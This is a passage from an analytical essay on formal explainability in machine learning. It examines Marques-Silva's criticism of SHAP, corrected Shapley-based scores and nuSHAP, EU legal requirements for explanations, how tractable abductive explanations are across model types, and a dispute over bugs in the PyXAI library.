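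Other researchers have raised similar doubts without using formal explanations. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued that Shapley values cause mathematical problems when used to measure importance, and that the remedies add complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. They also argued that Shapley values do not naturally suit what people want from explanations. Marques-Silva and Huang describe such earlier criticism as being about practical tools rather than fundamental limits. This understates the objections of Kumar and colleagues, which concern the values themselves.

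The defence only partly answers the argument about high-risk uses. It shows that a SHAP score need not be wrong, but it doesn't supply the guarantee that premise 1 requires about what settled a particular decision. Premise 2 therefore holds for SHAP, but it holds because SHAP measures something else, and "refutation" is too strong a word for that.

### Changing the payoff

The titles of the 2023 papers blame Shapley values. Marques-Silva has since narrowed the charge. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the trouble solely to SHAP's payoff function and keep Shapley's formula. They replace the expected output with a test of sufficiency:

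υ(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

In Létoffé's model, the payoff is now 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 0 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 raises the payoff from 0 to 1 whether it is fixed first or second, so it scores 1. Feature 2 never changes the payoff, so it scores 0. In the four-feature classifier, the new scores are 1/6 for features 1 and 3, 0 for feature 2 and 2/3 for feature 4, the only one that occurs in every AXp.

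The corrected scores are based on a measure of voting power that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. It measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, features take the place of voters, and sufficient sets take the place of winning coalitions. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is always zero.

Marques-Silva also tried a milder change, making the payoff the probability that the prediction stays the same. This removes the dependence on class labels and requires only a small edit to SHAP's code, but the problems with two-class models remain.

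The stricter payoff loses information that some users want. Adding a feature to a set can never make it less sufficient, so no score is negative, and the scores can't show which features counted against the prediction. A set that fixes the prediction for 99% of inputs gets a payoff of zero, the same as a set that doesn't help.

The corrected scores can also be slow to compute. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva argued that any score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for all others would be hard to compute, even for some models whose exact SHAP scores are easy to compute. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, which defines the corrected scores, identifies families of classifiers for which the calculation is manageable.

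### nuSHAP and its distance from SHAP

nuSHAP is a prototype that estimates the corrected scores. It draws a random order of the features, fixes them one by one, and notes which feature makes the set sufficient. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so. With the settings that the team used, each estimate has at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the true value.

That guarantee covers only the sampling of orders. Each estimate needs so many sufficiency checks that running them against the model itself would take too long, so nuSHAP runs them against a sample of inputs. A poor sample can bring back the fault that the new payoff was meant to remove. If the sample for Létoffé's model lacked the point (0,1), fixing x₂ = 1 would appear sufficient and the irrelevant feature would score 1/2.

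The team compared the two tools on 50 instances from each of ten datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. To compare the rankings they used rank-biased overlap, limited to the top five features and with most weight on the first three. It is 1 if the top five match in order and 0 if they have no feature in common. Marques-Silva presented these averages in July 2026:

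| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap | Mean overlap, ignoring the sign of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 |
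| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva concludes on his slide that the SHAP tool "produces results of very poor quality". The table doesn't establish that, because it measures how far SHAP is from nuSHAP, his own standard. Someone who thinks SHAP's payoff is the right one could read the same numbers as evidence against nuSHAP.

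The low figures also have more than one cause. The team ran SHAP's exact version on the four datasets with the fewest features, so the gap there mostly reflects the different payoffs. On the other datasets, SHAP's scores were also estimates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the payoff from estimation error. The number of features matters too. Two rankings of four features are bound to overlap, but the top five pixels in two rankings of 784 could come from the same stroke of a digit without any pixel appearing in both lists.

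The comparison shows that the choice of payoff matters in practice. On the adult dataset, which covers people's incomes, the two tools usually put different features at the top. nuSHAP was also faster on six of the eleven datasets and took about a sixth of SHAP's time on MNIST, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer SHAP.

### The call for retractions

SHAP is widely used in medicine, and Huang and Marques-Silva cite studies that apply Shapley-based explanations to oral and lung cancer, among other conditions. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva wrote that using non-rigorous XAI in high-risk settings fosters distrust. He ended his July 2026 talk with a warning to "beware of high-risk uses of SHAP" and asked whether the next step should be a mass retraction of papers, possibly hundreds of thousands.

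The warning follows from his results if a doctor or a loan officer treats the scores as the reasons for a single decision. The case for retractions is much weaker. A paper's conclusions are in doubt if they depend on reading SHAP scores in that way, but not if the researchers used SHAP to pick features for further study and then confirmed the findings by other means. Nobody can tell how many papers are of each kind without reading them, and his count covers papers that use SHAP, whether or not it led them to a false conclusion.

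## Whether high-risk uses need the guarantee and can get it

Marques-Silva partly bases premise 1 on official documents. He and Ignatiev cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI, recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, and papers from the US and Australian governments. These documents support the general aim of trustworthy AI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves add the claim that trustworthy AI needs explanations with guarantees of soundness.

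### What European law requires

The AI Act became law in 2024. Article 13 requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisations using it, such as banks, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system and the decision seriously affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover systems that run critical infrastructure, which is one of Marques-Silva's examples of high risk. Neither article requires a mathematical guarantee or prescribes a method of explanation.

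Article 13 doesn't bind anyone yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment that took effect that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The GDPR already applies, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted it in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have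 changed the result.

That suggestion resembles a contrastive explanation, although a CXp only names the features to change, not by how much. The ruling also supports Marques-Silva's case because an explanation that misdescribes the model can't convey the principles actually applied. But it leaves open how a company ensures its explanation is true. A lender with a short points-based scorecard can explain a refusal accurately without a solver, and a formal explanation with 40 features might fail the intelligibility test.

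### The argument from distrust

Marques-Silva's case doesn't depend on a legal duty. He and Ignatiev argue that unreliable explanations cause distrust. In their story, Clive, with Bessie as his lawyer, sues every bank that uses the same AI. The story is the only support they give for this prediction about how people react.

Distrust also requires someone to notice the mistake, and most applicants cannot compare the reasons they were given with a friend's. They are more likely to believe a false explanation and act on it. They might, for instance, spend a year trying to raise their income when a higher income would not have changed the decision. This harm supports premise 1 better than distrust does, because it occurs even if nobody discovers the error.

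### Which models a program can explain

Whether the guarantee is available depends mostly on the model. On his July 2026 slides, Marques-Silva sorts types of model by how hard it is to find one AXp:

| Type of model | In theory | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes, monotonic classifiers | Polynomial time | Effective |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard | Effective |
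| Neural networks, Bayesian networks | Hard | Ineffective |

Polynomial time means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The task is simple for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program sets all the other features to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the prediction is the same both times, it is the same for all values in between, so the program needs only two runs of the model instead of a search through the whole feature space.

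Naive Bayes classifiers are easy for a different reason. With two classes, each feature adds to a total score independently of the others. The program can therefore pick the most damaging value of each free feature separately and check whether the total still favours the same class.

These results concern finding any one AXp. Finding the AXp with the fewest features is hard even for decision trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention experiments in which looking for the smallest AXps did not make explanations much shorter, so using an AXp that isn't the smallest may be only a minor loss.

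No known method computes formal explanations quickly in every case for boosted trees or for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Marques-Silva replies that hardness in the worst case often doesn't matter in practice. He compares it to the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does. The evidence supports him when the task is to find a single explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that computing an AXp for a random forest took less time than running Anchors.

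Finding all the explanations is harder. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) tested a method based on logic programming on 20 datasets. The method succeeded on every decision tree and was competitive on random forests when finding one explanation, but it struggled to list all the explanations of a forest's prediction. This matters for the fairness test, which checks whether gender occurs in any explanation of a refusal, because finding one AXp without gender doesn't rule out another that includes it. In his talk at the SAT conference, Marques-Silva described a method that does this check for random forests without listing every AXp and is orders of magnitude faster than a direct translation into logic.

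### How large the models are

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (November 2026) gives an idea of the scale researchers now work at. The experiments cover 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets, with a five-minute limit for each formal explanation. The tree models have 50 trees per class, each three or four levels deep, and the largest becomes a formula with about 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses. The neural networks have two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 neurons.

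Tree models of this kind are a realistic choice for credit scoring, where the input is a table of facts about the applicant, though a bank may use many more trees. Premise 4 therefore has good support in credit scoring, the field of Marques-Silva's loan story.

Formal explanation has made very little progress on neural networks. The first experiments on abductive explanations (AXps) for neural networks date from 2019, and Marques-Silva told the SAT conference that there had been "no observable improvements since then". *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) puts the limit of the earlier tools at "a few tens of activation units".

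Large language models are far beyond this scale. With 20 inputs and two classes, a network with layers of 16 and 8 neurons has about 490 adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than 300 million times as many. The input is also a problem, because if every word of a prompt counts as a feature, the deletion algorithm needs one proof per word, and each proof has to cover every possible replacement for the words it leaves free. Premise 4 is false for these models, and Marques-Silva's work so far gives no reason to expect that plain AXps will become practical for them.

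### Guarantees that hold only nearby

One way to reach larger networks is to consider only inputs close to the instance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines distance-restricted explanations, which add a limit ε to the definition of a sufficient set:

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (x is within distance ε of v, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

A counterexample is now an adversarial example, an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. Researchers have spent years building tools that find adversarial examples in neural networks or prove that none exist, and the deletion algorithm can use these tools to answer its queries. Any improvement in the tools also makes explanations faster to compute. Researchers have since applied this type of explanation to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.

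An explanation that holds for nearby inputs can fail farther away, as the four-feature classifier shows. Let the distance between two inputs be the number of features on which they differ. At (0,0,1,1) with ε = 1, {4} is an explanation, because the prediction stays at 1 if x₄ = 1 and at most one other feature changes. But {4} isn't sufficient over the whole feature space, because at (1,0,0,1), two changes away, x₄ is still 1 and the classifier outputs 0. With ε = 2, the explanations are {1,4} and {3,4}, the same as the plain AXps.

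The restriction also brings back the problem of Clive and Bessie. If their applications differ by more than ε, the bank can give both the same reasons for opposite decisions, and both explanations will be formally correct. Unlike LIME, the method specifies a distance within which its explanation is proven to hold. But someone has to choose that distance, and there is no obvious way to do so for features such as income and occupation.

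### Guarantees that hold only with high probability

Another approach accepts a set of features if it fixes the prediction for a large enough share of inputs:

P(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ≥ δ

In the same example, the classifier outputs 1 at six of the eight points where x₄ = 1, so {4} reaches 75% if all inputs are equally likely. A user who accepts a 75% threshold gets an explanation with one feature instead of two.

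This is close to the precision that Anchors estimates, but a program that reasons about the model can calculate it exactly. The calculation is very hard in general, though Marques-Silva and his co-authors have found workable methods for decision trees and several other types of model. The calculation still needs an assumption about which inputs are likely, which was one of the weaknesses of Anchors.

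The deletion algorithm also loses one of its guarantees here, because fixing more features can make the prediction less certain. In the example, the probability of a 1 is 62.5% with nothing fixed but only 50% once x₂ is fixed at 0. The algorithm can therefore stop at a set from which it can't drop any single feature, even though dropping several at once would leave a set that meets the threshold.

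### Explanations computed from a sample

In 2025, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, gave up reasoning about the model altogether. They keep the definition of an AXp but replace the feature space with a sample, which is a list of inputs and their predictions. Their example has seven rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
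| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1,1,1), {1} and {2,4} are both sample-based AXps. {1} qualifies because every row in the sample with x₁ = 1 has the prediction 1. The sample has seven rows and omits the other nine possible inputs. When the paper adds them, three of them, (1,0,0,1), (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,1,1), have x₁ = 1 and the prediction 0, so {1} is no longer sufficient. The AXps for the complete table are {1,2} and {2,4}. Nobody could have told from the seven rows that {2,4} would remain an AXp and {1} would not.

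Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and call such AXps "optimistic", because new rows can only force an explanation to add features. The method is still stricter than Anchors, since it allows no exceptions within the sample. If a bank's sample contained all its past applicants, the explanation of Clive's refusal could not fit Bessie or anyone else the bank had approved, but it could fit someone who applies tomorrow and gets a loan.

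The method's advantage is scale. The team tested it on 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features, and finding one AXp took at most 71.3 seconds. That time excludes the earlier step of calculating all the contrastive explanations, which took almost nine hours on the slowest dataset. The algorithm can skip that step, but the reported times don't show how fast it runs without it. The team also explained rows of existing datasets and did not query any trained model. If the labels in a dataset are past outcomes, the method explains those outcomes, which may differ from a model's predictions.

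This is very different from Marques-Silva's position in 2022, when he and Ignatiev wrote that where rigour is paramount, direct access to the model and the ability to reason about it are "crucial requirements". Their objection that training data may be unavailable or out of date applies to a sample too. The 2025 paper gives practical reasons for the change: some models are difficult to translate into logic, and access to a model's details can reveal sensitive data. Those are good reasons to want such a method, but its guarantee covers only the sample, so it doesn't meet the standard that Marques-Silva uses to rule out Anchors in high-risk settings.

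### Long explanations and impossible inputs

Even a correct AXp may be too long to use. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this as an open problem and cite George Miller's 1956 paper, which put the number of items people can hold in mind at about seven. The problem is worst for images. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* shows a verified explanation of one handwritten digit that is "too large to be meaningful", even though it covers only small changes to the image. Marking the pixels whose change could alter the prediction was more helpful, because those pixels suggested how the digit could turn into another one.

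Sample-based explanations tend to be short, partly because a sample contains fewer exceptions to rule out than the whole feature space. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) used 35 datasets to test a method that looks for short explanations. Its explanations had 2.48 features on average, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible, and took less than a second to compute.

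The same trade-off applies to the objection that AXps guard against impossible inputs. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey mentions a way to infer from data the constraints that rule such inputs out. This saves an expert from writing them, but a program can't tell an impossible combination from one that hasn't occurred yet. If no applicant under 25 in the data owns a house, the program may treat young homeowners as impossible, and the explanation's guarantee won't cover the first one who applies. A sample-based AXp is the extreme case, since it ignores every input outside the sample.

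Length is also a poor measure of whether people understand an explanation. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues treat shorter rules as easier to understand, which is plausible, but they didn't test this on users. There appears to be no published experiment on whether people make better decisions with AXps than with SHAP charts or no explanation. Such a test could give loan officers some refusals caused by a flaw in the model and count how many they catch with each type of explanation. Until someone runs one, premise 1 rests on the argument that false explanations can do harm and the assumption that true ones help.

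### Bugs in the explainers

A proof that an algorithm is correct doesn't rule out mistakes in the software that implements it. *PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, presents a library that computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva checked the library's output in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025) and reported incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they used.

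PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and admitted one bug. When the trees of a random forest split evenly between two classes, the program applied the tie-break rule wrongly, which sometimes produced false explanations. They have fixed the bug, and they attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions.

Their example is a model that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. It approves patients over 5 if they are at most 30 or haven't had a particular vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only AXp in Marques-Silva's sense is that the patient is 25. PyXAI uses the conditions inside the model, so one of its explanations is that the patient is over 5 and at most 30. A doctor who knows that children must not take the medication would see from PyXAI's explanation that the model is wrong, but would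 not see it from "age 25".

The developers have a point about usefulness, but it isn't an argument against formal XAI, because Marques-Silva's group has proposed "inflated" explanations, which replace exact values with the widest range that still guarantees the prediction. In this example, an inflated explanation would also give the range from 5 to 30. The dispute does show that "formally correct" means little to users unless they know which definition the software follows.

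The admitted bug affects premise 3 more directly, because PyXAI gave users false explanations when it was supposed to rule them out. With an exact definition, a second solver can at least look for such errors by searching for a counterexample. A more ambitious remedy is certification, which means proving by computer that the explainer's answers are correct. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey reports certification only for monotonic classifiers, which are among the easiest models to explain.
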